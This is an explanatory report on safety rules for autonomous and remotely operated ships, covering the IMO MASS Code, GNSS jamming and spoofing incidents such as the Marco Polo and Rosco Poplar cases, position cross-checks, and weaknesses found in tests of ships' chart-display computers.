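# Safety and security requirements for AI-operated and remotely connected ships

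## The ships, their systems and the bodies that regulate them

The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, as a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The voluntary code, in effect since 1 July 2026, comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency in which states agree rules for shipping. The definition covers a wide range of ships, including a fully crewed freighter with software that steers it across open water and a ship with nobody aboard and an operator watching from an office. Ships with nobody aboard were still few in May 2026, according to IMO (2026), though a growing number had completed trials.

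Under the Code's preamble, a ship is a MASS if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform. More automation alone does not make an ordinary ship a MASS; autopilots, for example, have steered ships since the 1920s. "Augments" is a vague term, and in practice much depends on the flag administration, the authority of the state whose flag the ship flies. The Code applies only where that authority judges compliance with the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

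### Advice, decisions and distance

Some software only advises. It might warn of a converging ship and propose a turn to starboard, but an officer decides and moves the helm. Michael Kei, a vice president at the American classification society ABS, treats such tools as an early, "non-autonomous" step. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) describes autonomy as a continuum on which higher levels are not always better.

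Some software makes decisions and acts on them. In the IMO code, "autonomous" describes only processes or equipment that, under specified conditions, determine control actions without human intervention. A control action means gathering information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying one out.

A remote operator is a qualified person who runs some or all of a ship's functions from a remote operations centre (ROC) away from the ship. The operator may steer the ship directly over a radio link or only supervise the software that steers it.

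The distinction between these arrangements matters for safety rules because they fail in different ways. Bad advice causes harm only if an officer accepts it, but a bad autonomous decision takes effect unless someone intervenes. A remote operator cannot affect the ship once the link is lost.

One voyage can combine all of this. The record that accompanies a ship's MASS certificate contains a form with a line for each function in each phase of the voyage, showing who or what performs the function, who supervises it, and where each of them is. An invented coastal voyage might fill it in like this:

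| Voyage phase | Function | Performed by | Supervised by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving port | Steering and speed | Officer on the bridge, with software advice | Master, on board |
| Open water | Collision avoidance | Autonomous navigation system, on board | Officer on the bridge |
| Whole voyage | Engine monitoring | Software, on board | Chief engineer, ashore |
| Approach to port | Steering and speed | Remote operator, ashore | Master, on board |

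The Code calls each such arrangement a "mode of operation". Navigation alone consists of planning the voyage, maintaining situational awareness, avoiding collision and grounding, and following the route. Any of these may be autonomous or remote while the crew handles the others.

In a scoping exercise that began in 2018, the IMO checked its existing treaties using an older scheme that assigned the whole ship one of four degrees of autonomy. At degree one, seafarers work aboard with automated support. At degree two, people elsewhere operate the ship but seafarers remain on board. At degree three, the ship is operated remotely with no crew aboard, and at degree four its own systems make the decisions. The scale combines who makes the decisions with where the people are, so a ship whose software navigates from port to port while a full crew supervises could be placed in degree one because of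 the crew or degree four because of the software. The exercise allowed a ship to change degree during a voyage, but at any given time one degree had to cover both the engine room and the bridge.

An article in gCaptain, a shipping news site, still describes the Code as covering the four degrees, although the adopted text contains no such scale. Shipping Australia (2026), an industry association, correctly says that the Code covers how functions are designed, limited and monitored instead of grading the ship. This means nobody can sum up a ship in one word any more, but requirements can apply to the specific functions that need them. For example, a ship with remote engine monitoring and a human helmsman has to meet requirements for its data link, but not for a collision-avoidance system it doesn't have.

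### From the satellite receiver to the rudder

Most of these functions use the same few instruments, and a position report shows how they connect. The report starts at a receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS. The receiver times the arrival of satellite signals to calculate its antenna's position and speed, and the current time. It typically sends out a new result every second.

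Several devices use the position calculated by the ship's receiver. The electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) shows the ship on an official chart and compares its position with the planned route and the charted depths. The automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts the position by radio, together with the ship's identity, course and speed, so that other ships and shore stations can plot it. The ship also receives AIS broadcasts from nearby ships, and the officer's screen shows each one at the position its own receiver calculated.

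Radar measures the distance and bearing of whatever reflects its pulses without using satellites, and a camera shows a buoy where it actually is. Many bridges, however, overlay radar echoes and AIS symbols on a chart centred on the ship's satellite position.

ECDIS can pass the route and position to an autopilot in track-control mode, which moves the rudder whenever the ship appears to have left the route. An autonomous navigation system does the same, and may also change course to avoid other vessels and set the engine's speed. A satellite link carries the position, camera images and machinery readings to the people ashore.

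If the satellite receiver reports a point 300 metres east of the ship's true position, ECDIS shows the ship to the right of a northbound track. The autopilot steers left until the reported position is back on the line, which leaves the real ship 300 metres west of it, perhaps over shallower water than the chart display indicates. AIS broadcasts the false position to everyone nearby. The remote operator sees the ship on its route, and the depth alarm stays silent because it checks the depth at the reported position. A second satellite receiver guards against a broken unit, but if the signals are false, both receivers will probably report the same wrong position.

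A source that does not depend on satellites can reveal an error in the satellite position. For example, a radar echo from a headland may not line up with the chart, or an officer may notice the error by looking out of the window. A ship with no one on the bridge loses the officer's view, and a remote operator sees only what the cameras and the link allow. The IMO code requires a navigation system to continuously monitor all the information needed for safe navigation, but its provisions on situational awareness do not explicitly require the system to compare the satellite position with an independent one.

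Securing the data link does not close this gap. The Code calls for data between ship and shore to arrive intact and from authenticated sources, but a false position sent by the ship itself can meet both conditions. The same limit applies to the VHF data exchange system, a successor to AIS that states have accepted as an alternative from 2028. IMO expects the system's authentication to reduce the risk of counterfeit ship reports. Authentication should make it harder to broadcast in another ship's name, but it cannot correct an inaccurate position that a ship sends in good faith.

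### Who makes the rules and who applies them

No single authority oversees all this equipment. The IMO writes the rules, and states certify and inspect ships, often through private bodies. The last column below follows the IMO code, which supplements the older treaties, which remain in force.

| Body or instrument | What it does | Bearing on autonomous and remotely operated ships |
|---|---|---|
| IMO | Provides the forum in which states agree international shipping rules | Adopted the MASS Code in May 2026 |
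| Flag administration | Certifies the ships on its state's register | Approves the ship's concept of operations and certifies both ship and ROC |
| Coastal state | Manages traffic and protects its waters, within the law of the sea | May add safety measures within its jurisdiction |
| Port state | Inspects foreign ships in its ports and can detain unsafe ones | Can check the MASS certificate that the ship should carry |
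| Classification society | Writes technical rules and surveys ships against them | Can issue the certificates if the flag administration has recognised it |
| SOLAS, the safety-of-life-at-sea convention | Sets binding standards for construction, equipment and operation | Still applies, with the Code as a supplement |
| COLREG, the collision regulations | Lay down lookout, right of way, lights and signals | Apply as they do to any ship, with no special privilege |
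| STCW, the seafarer-training convention | Sets minimum training, certification and watchkeeping standards | Gives the minimum level for remote operators' qualifications |
| ISM, the safety-management code | Obliges the operating company to run a documented safety system | That system extends to the ROC |
| ISPS, the security code | Requires security assessments and plans for ships and ports | Covers the ROC as well as the ship |

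The remote operations centre fits awkwardly into this structure because the older instruments were written for ships run by people on board. Under the Code, a centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, issued by that ship's flag administration or a society acting for it. A centre that controls ships under three flags therefore answers to three administrations, and each must also approve the centre's plan for sharing out watches. The Code gives no certifying role to the state where the centre is located.

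### Ships and trials in 2026

The largest group of ships in regular service belongs to MEGURI 2040, a Japanese programme that the Nippon Foundation, a private grant-making body, has financed since 2020. Its second stage put autonomous navigation systems on four ships, all of which had passed government inspection by 27 March 2026 (The Nippon Foundation, 2026). The passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto came first, in December 2025. The newly built container ship Genbu, 134.9 metres long, followed on 30 January 2026 on a route linking Kobe, Osaka, Nagoya, Yokohama and Tokyo. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) describes its navigation as "Level 4-equivalent". The other two are the Mikage, a 65-metre container ship for the Kobe–Nagoya route, and a roll-on/roll-off cargo ship of 11,413 gross tons.

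Two shore centres support them, one at the headquarters of the electronics maker Furuno in Nishinomiya and the other inside a cargo trailer that staff can move to safety after a disaster. Both have taken part in the tests since July 2025, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*. The foundation calls their work remote navigation support, which may involve much less than steering from shore.

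The ships described here as "fully autonomous" still carry a crew. NYK (2026), the Japanese shipping group, explains that a ship passing the first government inspection still needs human involvement in every task of the navigation system. Passing the second allows it to sail with only its crew, without the system's developers on board. The label is also used more broadly than it once was. In the plan that NYK (2023) published, only the new container ship was to have a fully autonomous system, and the other three were to have "some autonomous operation". Full-scale commercialisation was due by 2025, but Japan's transport ministry now speaks of creating the conditions for it by around 2030.

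Norway is moving crew ashore one job at a time. The electric container ship Yara Birkeland has carried fertiliser on an 11-nautical-mile run from Herøya to Brevik since 2022. It made its first autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. Yara, the fertiliser company behind it, reported after two years of service that regulatory issues still kept a crew of three aboard. Since then, the engineering watch has begun to move ashore. A remote centre run by the company Massterly won approval to supervise one ship in July 2025 and two in October, and in February 2026 it began a trial with three: Yara Birkeland and the cargo ships Marit and Therese. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes the shore technician coordinating with bridge teams still on board.

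By about June 2026 three ships, evidently the same ones, were sailing without a chief engineer aboard, and one engineer ashore looked after all three. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, adds that Marit still had two people on board pending final approval. The navigator is next in line to move ashore, followed by the captain. Yara Birkeland, often presented as the first autonomous container ship, therefore still had a crew at the last report, four years into service.

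A third approach would keep the crew aboard but let them leave the bridge. On 16 June 2026 the Korean shipowner Polaris Shipping, the navigation-software company Avikus, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and ABS announced a study of a "conditional unmanned bridge" for a 325,000-tonne ore carrier. Nobody would stand watch on the bridge in defined low-risk conditions, such as open ocean with little traffic. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), Polaris supplies operating data, including how quickly its crews respond; Avikus defines the navigation system; the shipyard works out changes to the vessel; and ABS reviews safety and looks for gaps against current rules. The partners have agreed to produce a technical publication, and no ship has yet sailed this way under the agreement. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned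 Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* contrasts the idea with the "assisted navigation" that most such ventures have pursued. Avikus, which would be selling the technology, expects this to be the first kind of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the Code.

Ships that operate with nobody aboard are small and mostly carry instruments instead of cargo. SINTEF's example is Reach Remote 1, a remotely operated 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed. The survey company Ocean Infinity uses several uncrewed vessels at a time for coastal surveillance in the Middle East, all overseen from one control centre ashore. Operators there monitor the work and intervene when required, according to Haagensen (2026), an executive at the company, in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*.

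Almost none of these vessels clearly falls under the new Code, which covers cargo ships within SOLAS chapter I, generally those of 500 gross tons or more on international voyages. This excludes the Japanese ferry because it is a passenger ship, the Japanese and Norwegian cargo ships while they trade domestically, and the survey craft because they are too small, although the IMO has invited governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. Only the Polaris ore carrier is a clear candidate, and operating it with an empty bridge is still being studied.

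## False and lost satellite positions

Position integrity is the degree of trust that a navigator or navigation system can place in a reported position, including a timely warning when the position is no longer safe to use. A receiver can be accurate on average and still lack integrity. If its position is within five metres of the truth for 999 days and wrong by a nautical mile on the next, with no warning, its average error is still under seven metres, but it is not safe to rely on for steering a ship past a reef.

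Losing the satellite position is usually a smaller problem than receiving a false one. When the position is lost, an alarm sounds, and the crew or the software can slow down, take bearings or use some other method. A plausible false position triggers no alarm or response, and the autopilot carries on. A lost position can also become a false one. This happened gradually on the ferry Marco Polo in 2023 because the chart display filled the gap with an estimate.

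### Four causes that news reports mix up

GNSS and AIS both depend on radio, which leaves them open to interference, as the UK Hydrographic Office (2025) explains in a guide for crews. A ship may also appear in the wrong place for other reasons.

| Cause | What happens | What the bridge sees | What others see on AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Radio interference stops the receiver from using satellite signals | Usually a lost position and an alarm | A missing, frozen or erratic ship |
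| Spoofing | Counterfeit satellite signals produce a false position or time | Often a normal display with the ship in the wrong place | The same false position |
| Equipment failure | A receiver, antenna or piece of software goes wrong by itself | An alarm, or a false position without one | Depends on which receiver feeds the AIS |
| Falsified AIS | Someone deliberately broadcasts a false position or identity | The ship's true position | A false ship, place or name |

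Even specialists confuse jamming with spoofing. In Ship Management International's *Pole Star Global comments on MSC vessel grounding after reported GPS jamming*, an executive at a ship-tracking company attributes a grounding to "GPS jamming" but then describes fake signals, which are spoofing. On a tracking map, a ship that is receiving false signals can look exactly like one whose crew is hiding its whereabouts. The cause matters for regulation because the remedies have little in common. For example, a spare antenna helps if the first one breaks, but it doesn't stop a crew from lying about the ship's position.

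### Interference in the Black Sea, the Red Sea and the Gulf

In June 2017, ships off Novorossiysk in the Black Sea reported satellite positions at an inland airport. The US Maritime Administration warned ships of GPS interference in the area. Outside specialists inferred that the signals were being spoofed because several ships showed the same false location at once, which a broken receiver could not explain.

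The evidence for spoofing in the best-known recent case is weaker than the case's reputation suggests. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Three days later, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reported that Windward, a company that analyses ship movements, thought spoofing was the likely cause. Pole Star Global agreed, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. GPS was certainly being disrupted in the Red Sea around that time. gCaptain reported that, the day before the grounding, UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), which collects security reports from merchant ships, had announced corroborating accounts of disruption lasting several hours.

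The tracking companies worked mainly from the ship's AIS broadcasts. The broadcast positions jumped about, and one was some 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). That is good evidence of disturbed satellite reception, but it doesn't explain the grounding, because no officer would follow a position 80 km inland. Either the false position was at some stage much closer to the true one, or the crew knew that GPS was useless and made some other mistake. The voyage recorder and the crew's testimony could show which. The attribution to spoofing comes from companies that sell tracking data, not from an accident investigation, and MSC, the operator, had not confirmed it when Inside GNSS wrote about the case.

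Reports disagreed on where the MSC Antonia ran aground. Inside GNSS placed the shoals south of Jeddah. Shipping Telegraph's *MSC Antonia still stranded after running aground off Jeddah* gave a position about 20 nautical miles north-west of the city, citing a claims firm that gave no cause for the grounding. A consultant quoted in Riviera's *MSC box ship grounds in apparent GPS jamming incident* interpreted the AIS data as showing a ship aground 100 nautical miles to the south. He also called the track highly erratic, so there is little reason to trust the AIS position.

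The tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided 24 nautical miles off the United Arab Emirates on 17 June 2025. They were in an area of intense jamming and AIS spoofing, as gCaptain noted, and some vessels in the Gulf had begun to sail only by daylight. In a preliminary finding carried by Aletihad (2025), the Emirati energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgment by one of the ships. The ministry drew no link with electronic interference, according to Baird Maritime's *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says*. Front Eagle's owner, Frontline, told Lloyd's List that the collision was a navigational incident unrelated to the regional conflict, and promised a full investigation. The preliminary finding doesn't rule out interference, since bad data on a screen can lead to a misjudgment, but the collision is not a proven case of it.

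UKMTO received significantly more reports of interference from the Red Sea and the Gulf between 3 and 7 October 2025 than in the same period a week earlier, according to *UKMTO warns of AIS jamming in Red Sea region* (Freight News, 2025). War between Iran, the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. In early March, more than 1,100 vessels in the Gulf had their positioning disrupted within 24 hours, and some were falsely shown at airports, according to industry reports collected in Marina Civil's *GNSS disruption causing navigational challenges in the Strait of Hormuz*.

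Interference has risen and fallen with the fighting. It eased in the Strait of Hormuz in late June, shortly after a US–Iranian memorandum, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN in *Трафік через Ормузьку протоку неухильно зростає, а GPS-перешкод стає менше* (2026). The United States ended the ceasefire on 8 July. By 24 September the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which publishes security notices for the region, was again reporting recurring GNSS interference in the Gulf. The latest count, from 17 November, is up to 1,000 affected ships a day, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026).

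Most of the thousand affected ships were probably not passing through the strait but elsewhere in the region, many of them at anchor. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) shows only 39 full transits in the week to 7 August, about 4% of the pre-war average, and traffic was still far below normal in November. These transit figures are uncertain because UKMTO derived them from AIS. JMIC reported that in September, tracking data showed single-digit numbers of transits while a US naval office counted about 30 a day. Ships that switch off their AIS or broadcast false data may account for much of that gap.

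Nobody has claimed responsibility for the interference. According to heise online's *Iran War*, military analysts mainly suspect Iran, but US forces reportedly also jam signals to protect their sites from drones. *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* reports that researchers at the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory also think both sides are probably involved. A merchant ship may therefore lose its satellite position because of a friendly state's air defences, and a rule that treats interference only as a hostile attack would not cover this.

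In *MARCO POLO* (2025), the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority noted reports of GNSS disruption in Swedish waters in recent years. It also found that no Swedish authority was responsible for monitoring GPS and warning ships when it was unreliable. The accident that led to this finding involved no attacker.

### Marco Polo: a lost position that became a false one

Marco Polo, a 150-metre passenger and vehicle ferry, left Trelleborg late on 21 October 2023 for Karlshamn, further along the Swedish coast. It had two GPS receivers. An old Leica model fed the chart display and the radars, and a second receiver fed the AIS. A switch at the chart table determined which receiver supplied the navigation system.

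At 02:00 local time the Leica receiver's date changed to March 2004, and the chart display and radars rejected its position. GPS satellites broadcast the date as a week number that restarts every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years, and old software can assign a week to the wrong cycle.

The display switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, heading, speed, time elapsed and an allowance for current. Alarms sounded repeatedly for ten minutes during a change of watch. The crew acknowledged them all but did nothing else. The departing officer had seen similar faults before and assumed that his relief knew what to do. The relief, on his first voyage on this route, decided that only one radar had lost its position. Once someone had acknowledged the alarm, the only sign on the chart display that the position was an estimate was a small marking in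 a sidebar.

From about 03:00 the ferry headed north towards the island of Hanö, and the plan was to clear it by 0.8 nautical miles. The display allowed for two degrees of drift to starboard, but the real drift was two to three degrees to port. At 17 knots, the resulting error of four to five degrees amounts to roughly 2.4 to 3 nautical miles after two hours.

At 05:05 the ferry passed on the wrong side of the island, with thick fog in places. Eight minutes later it struck a shoal, slowed from 17 knots to 9, shook for about 20 seconds and carried on. The master came to the bridge and checked the chart display, which showed the ship on its route. At 05:24 the ferry grounded again and stuck. The display showed it drifting in 30 metres of water, so the master thought it had lost propulsion.

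The master called the rescue centre at 06:24. The operator could see the ferry's true track on AIS, because the receiver feeding the AIS had kept working, and told him that he appeared to be on a shoal. The master answered that his display showed a depth of 30 metres. He accepted that he was on the shoal only after a second call, at 06:49, when the centre asked him to check the position on a paper chart. Nobody was hurt, but by one specialist estimate between 49 and 81 cubic metres of heavy fuel oil leaked into the bay.

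The ferry had the equipment to detect the error. Hanö rises 58 metres above the sea and shows clearly on radar, and the recorded radar picture shows the ferry passing between the island and the mainland. The echo sounder, which measures the depth below the hull, was off from departure until after the second grounding. The Swedish investigators blamed inadequate procedures for navigating after the loss of the GPS signal, and listed the crew's reliance on a single method as a contributing cause. They recommended that the operator, TT-Line, improve its watch handovers, navigation procedures and training, and asked the government to look for ways to reduce the risk from GNSS disruption. TT-Line has since fitted a second chart display and two receivers that switch over automatically if one fails.

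The finding on receiver standards may matter more for automated ships. Newer software would have extended the Leica's life, but its manuals did not mention the need to update, and no rule required anyone to check or update the software in a marine GPS receiver. Several other ships with the same model and software version reportedly had the same fault. The Swedish Transport Agency has said its market surveillance will address updates to critical instruments.

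### Rosco Poplar: a wrong position with no alarm

In the early hours of 4 May 2022, the 225-metre bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within about 200 metres of Bond Reef, in the Great Barrier Reef. Ships normally clear the reef by about 1,500 metres. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* (ATSB, 2024), describes a clearer case of integrity failure than Marco Polo's, because the faulty receiver continued to indicate normal operation.

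The ship had three GPS units, but a selector switch passed on the output of only one. That unit supplied both chart displays, both radars and the AIS. The pilot had brought a tablet that could have shown an independent position, but he had not set it up that way, so it also used the ship's data and all the screens agreed.

Receivers attach a quality figure to each position, called the horizontal dilution of precision, which describes how well the satellites in use are spread across the sky. Multiplying this figure by the typical error in the measured distances to the satellites gives the expected horizontal error, so a 3-metre error and a figure of 2 imply about 6 metres. The figure cannot show whether the measurements themselves are false. On Rosco Poplar it had been moving between 1 and 7, with quality alerts on the radars, while the position was still good. At 02:17 it dropped to 1, an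 excellent value, and stayed there for nearly 55 minutes while the position went wrong without any quality alerts.

By 02:35 the crew could see that the radar echo of another ship, Camellia Island, no longer matched that ship's AIS symbol. Radar does not rely on broadcast coordinates, so a gap between the two means that one of the ships has its own position wrong. Nobody acted on the discrepancy. The second mate had just finished entering the route into the radars by hand, and from 02:39 he and the master spent about 20 minutes discussing a different mismatch, between the headings shown on the radar and on the chart display.

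At 03:01 the second mate cross-checked the position and found the ship on track. But he used a lighthouse range and bearing that the chart display had calculated from the false GPS position, so the check could not reveal the error. By then the ship had been in the red sector of that light, which marks unsafe water, for about five minutes. The pilot noticed the red light at 03:11 and ordered a turn. The GPS alarms sounded about a minute later, when the unit lost its position altogether. The unit regained a correct position after 36 seconds, and the ship's symbol jumped 1,704 metres to the east.

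A traffic operator ashore received a grounding alert at 03:13, thought it was a software error and did not reach Rosco Poplar until 03:36. He had poorer information than the Swedish rescue centre because the ship's AIS had been broadcasting the false position.

The manufacturer thought the likely cause was an internal antenna failure. Technicians had replaced the units before ATSB's investigators came aboard, so nobody could test them. Interference is unlikely because no other ship in the area reported an error. The technicians also rewired the bridge so that different instruments could use different receivers. But ATSB's formal recommendation concerned Australia's system for assessing pilots. This pilot had made 1,684 passages through the channel and had passed four check voyages since 2015 with no deficiencies noted.

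It is hard to judge how typical these two bridges were. In The Mission to Seafarers' *Prepare for the unexpected*, an insurance club's representative says that most watchkeepers are managing interference well and that awareness has improved, but this is one person's informed impression rather than a survey result. Harding reported that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional techniques because of the disruption around Hormuz, which suggests that some owners are less sure.

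### What an automated ship should check

Insurers tell crews to compare GPS with radar and visual bearings, as Forbes-Gearey does in *Safety alert Persian Gulf and GPS spoofing*. This works only if an officer has time to do it. An autonomous navigation system relying on the same single receiver would have steered Rosco Poplar towards the same reef, so the software has to make the comparison continuously. The IMO code should explicitly require this, but does not.

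A common form of the test sounds an alarm when the distance between two independent positions exceeds *k*√(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the expected errors of the two sources and *k* sets how readily the alarm sounds. If the expected error is 10 metres for GPS and 100 metres for a radar fix, and *k* is 3, the alarm sounds when the positions differ by more than about 300 metres. Rosco Poplar was already 1,000 metres off at 02:52, so with a usable radar fix, this test would have warned the bridge at least 19 minutes earlier than the red light did.

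Which sources to compare is the harder question, because each would have caught some of these errors and missed others.

**A second satellite receiver** would have exposed the fault on both ships if the system had compared the two outputs. Automatic switching of the kind TT-Line installed would have worked on Marco Polo, where the navigation system rejected the bad receiver's data. It might not have helped on Rosco Poplar, where the bad receiver reported itself healthy. A second receiver offers little protection against spoofing. Counterfeit signals come from a single antenna, while real ones arrive from satellites in different parts of the sky, as the engineer Todd Humphreys explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*. Receivers that sense direction could detect this difference, but an ordinary spare unit cannot.

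**Matching radar against the charted coast** is the strongest check in this record. It would have caught both errors, and it should also catch spoofing near land. It is weak in open water, where there is nothing fixed to measure, and along low coasts with few landmarks. Radar is also not wholly separate from GPS, which synchronises ships' clocks and regulates radar equipment, according to the UT Austin researchers. Marco Polo's radar picture stayed correct when its GPS feed stopped, but designers should still confirm for each installation that radar works correctly without GPS.

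Cameras could have detected the colour of the light near Bond Reef from about 02:56, about 15 minutes before the pilot noticed it. They would have been little use to Marco Polo in fog.

**Depth** readings would have contradicted Marco Polo's display when the ferry was aground on a shoal but the display put it in 30 metres of water, and probably earlier, in the shallows near Hanö. They are of little use over a flat seabed, where the depth may be the same several miles away, and near a steep reef the warning may come too late. The sounder must also feed the navigation system. Before the Australian icebreaker Nuyina grounded off Heard Island, its crew had turned off the navigational echo sounders to protect survey work. A survey sonar was still measuring the depth, but its data did not reach the chart display and so could not set off a shallow-water alarm, according to gCaptain's *ATSB preliminary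 report sheds light on research icebreaker's grounding off Heard Island*.

**Dead reckoning** catches sudden jumps, such as a position that moves 80 km inland between two updates, but it can miss errors that grow slowly. Between 02:52 and 03:11, Rosco Poplar's position error grew at about 1.2 knots in a channel where the predicted tidal stream reached 5.4 knots. Software comparing GPS with heading and speed through the water could easily have mistaken the difference for current.

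When dead reckoning replaces GPS instead of checking it, the estimate needs a time limit. Allowing for a five-degree error at 17 knots, Marco Polo's estimated position could have been wrong by 0.8 nautical miles, its entire planned clearance from Hanö, after about 32 minutes. The display continued to show a single point for hours, with no indication of uncertainty. An automated system should show the growing area in which the ship might be, and should treat the position as lost once that area reaches a hazard.

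Other radio signals may eventually help ships find their position. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* proposes using signals from communications satellites and mobile-phone masts. Masts serve only coastal waters, and a remotely operated ship that takes its position from the same satellite link that carries its commands could lose both at once.

A remote operations centre could routinely compare the ship's AIS position with the one its navigation system is using. This check costs little and would have worked for Marco Polo, whose AIS and chart display used different receivers. On Rosco Poplar, both positions came from the same unit and would have agreed. Shore radar, where it exists, avoids that problem.

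Marco Polo's alarms worked, but people silenced them. A position alarm should therefore stay prominent until an independent source has confirmed where the ship is, and acknowledging it should not restore a normal-looking screen. The software should also not assume that the newer or stranger of two positions is the false one. When Rosco Poplar's symbol jumped 1,704 metres, it moved to the ship's true position for the first time in over half an hour, and a filter against sudden jumps would have rejected that position. When two positions disagree, the system should treat the ship's position as unknown and switch to the fallback its operating limits prescribe, until a third source resolves the disagreement.

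## Weaknesses and malware in ships' navigation computers

A ship's position can also become wrong after it leaves the satellite receiver, in the computers that display and use it. An ECDIS is usually a desktop computer running chart software on a general-purpose operating system. It has the same kinds of weakness as an office computer, but it is harder to update, and an error can run the ship aground.

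The evidence about ships' navigation computers comes from tests, demonstrations and incidents, which news reports often mix up. A test can show that a computer contains a known flaw, but not that anyone could reach the flaw on a working ship. A demonstration, usually done with the owner's help, shows that interference can succeed on one ship. An incident shows that something went wrong in service, but the few published cases aren't enough to show how often this happens.

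### What tests of chart displays found

*Preparing for Cyber Battleships* (Dyryavyy, 2014) describes an early test by NCC Group, a British security company, of the demonstration version of one major manufacturer's ECDIS, a system that ships have to carry. The tester found an outdated third-party component and exposed services with too few restrictions. These flaws allowed him to read, replace or delete any file on the computer. Dyryavyy called the shortcomings both serious and trivial.

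The test covered one product on an ordinary PC, without the protections a ship's network might have added, and could not show how many ships had the same flaws. NCC Group also sells security testing, so it had some interest in finding problems. Dyryavyy still offered a useful explanation for the flaws, writing that manufacturers were relying mainly on the fact that few people could get access to an ECDIS.

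Researchers at the University of Rijeka in Croatia later ran a vulnerability scan on the only ECDIS aboard a docked training ship (Svilicic, Rudan and colleagues, 2019, *Shipboard ECDIS Cyber Security*). This kind of scan checks for publicly known weaknesses without attempting an attack, and it can't find undiscovered flaws.

The scan found 15 weaknesses in this ECDIS, four of high severity and 11 of medium severity, even though the model was type-approved, meaning certified against the IMO's performance standards. The ECDIS also had the latest chart software and current security updates for its operating system, although the operating system's maker was about to end support. Fourteen of the weaknesses came from one third-party component, a web server that the chart software did not necessarily need. The other was in a file-sharing service that came with the operating system.

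Although the system was approved and maintained, its web server was already obsolete when the ECDIS was installed. The model received its approval in July 2016, the web server's developers stopped supporting that version in December 2017, and the ECDIS went aboard about 15 months later, in March 2019. Type approval is evidence about a model on a particular date, and a ship may use that model for many years afterwards.

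Svilicic and colleagues judged the risk acceptable for a short time, provided that someone drew up a plan to fix it. The ship's officers told them in interviews that the crew controlled access to the equipment, followed security procedures and updated the charts with a memory stick from the manufacturer. The ECDIS had no connection to the internet or to the ship's internal network.

Obsolete components may remain in use because responsibility for maintenance is divided. Svilicic, Brčić and colleagues (2019) point out in *Raising Awareness on Cyber Security of ECDIS*, a study of a set of ECDIS installations, that IMO standards and circulars regulate the maintenance of the chart software. Shipowners arrange maintenance of the underlying hardware and software, with support from the manufacturer. An owner can therefore keep the charts and chart software current, as the rules require, and still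 run them on an obsolete computer.

Updating that computer is also risky. The Rijeka researchers warned that changes to the operating system or other components could disrupt the chart software, and advised owners to leave the work to people authorised by the manufacturer. Some ship systems cannot take security updates or run antivirus software because of their type approval, according to *The Guidelines on Cyber Security Onboard Ships* (2024), produced by the shipowners' association BIMCO and other industry bodies. A rule requiring crews to install every update immediately would therefore remove some of these weaknesses but cause some new failures.

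### What has changed since the tests

Standards have improved more than the equipment already at sea. In 2019 the International Electrotechnical Commission was still drafting IEC 63154, a cybersecurity standard for navigation and radio equipment. The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO) now refers to it in guidance on protecting ECDIS, along with IEC 61162-460, a standard for securing the networks that link bridge equipment. Newly built ships must also meet classification societies' cyber-resilience rules, which have applied since July 2024.

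Chart data is better protected than the computers that display it. Most commercial chart services use an IHO scheme that encrypts the data and lets an ECDIS check that it comes from a trusted provider. But the IMO and IHO require every ECDIS to be able to load unencrypted charts, so the protection depends partly on which charts the crew loads.

Many ECDIS units still ran Windows XP or an older operating system when IHO wrote its guidance in 2023. Microsoft had ended general support for Windows XP in 2014, the year of the NCC Group study. IHO gives no count, and none of the published tests covers enough ships to estimate one. It is reasonable to assume that an older ECDIS has known weaknesses until its owner shows otherwise, but not that every ECDIS has the flaws found in 2014 or 2019.

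### When the backup fails for the same reason

A ship may sail without paper charts if it has a second type-approved ECDIS, with official charts, as an independent backup. In practice, the second unit is often identical to the first. In *Paperless ship navigation*, Svilicic, Kristić and Žuškin tested two networked ECDIS workstations that backed each other up. They traced the critical threat to uncontrolled networking between unmaintained units with identical hardware and software.

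Two such units protect against a failed disk or a broken screen, which will probably affect only one of them. They protect much less against software faults, since both run the same software, or against malware, which can spread from one to the other over the network.

Reliability engineers describe this with a common-cause factor, β, the share of one unit's failures that also take out the other. If each unit has a probability *p* of failing on a voyage, the probability of losing both is roughly (1 − β)²*p*² + β*p*. If *p* is 1% and the units are fully independent (β = 0), the ship loses both on one voyage in 10,000. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, it loses both on about one voyage in 930. If every failure is shared, it loses both on one voyage in 100, the same as with a single unit. These values of *p* and β are invented, and nobody has published a measured β for ECDIS, but the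 example shows that even a modest share of common failures can make losing both units much more likely.

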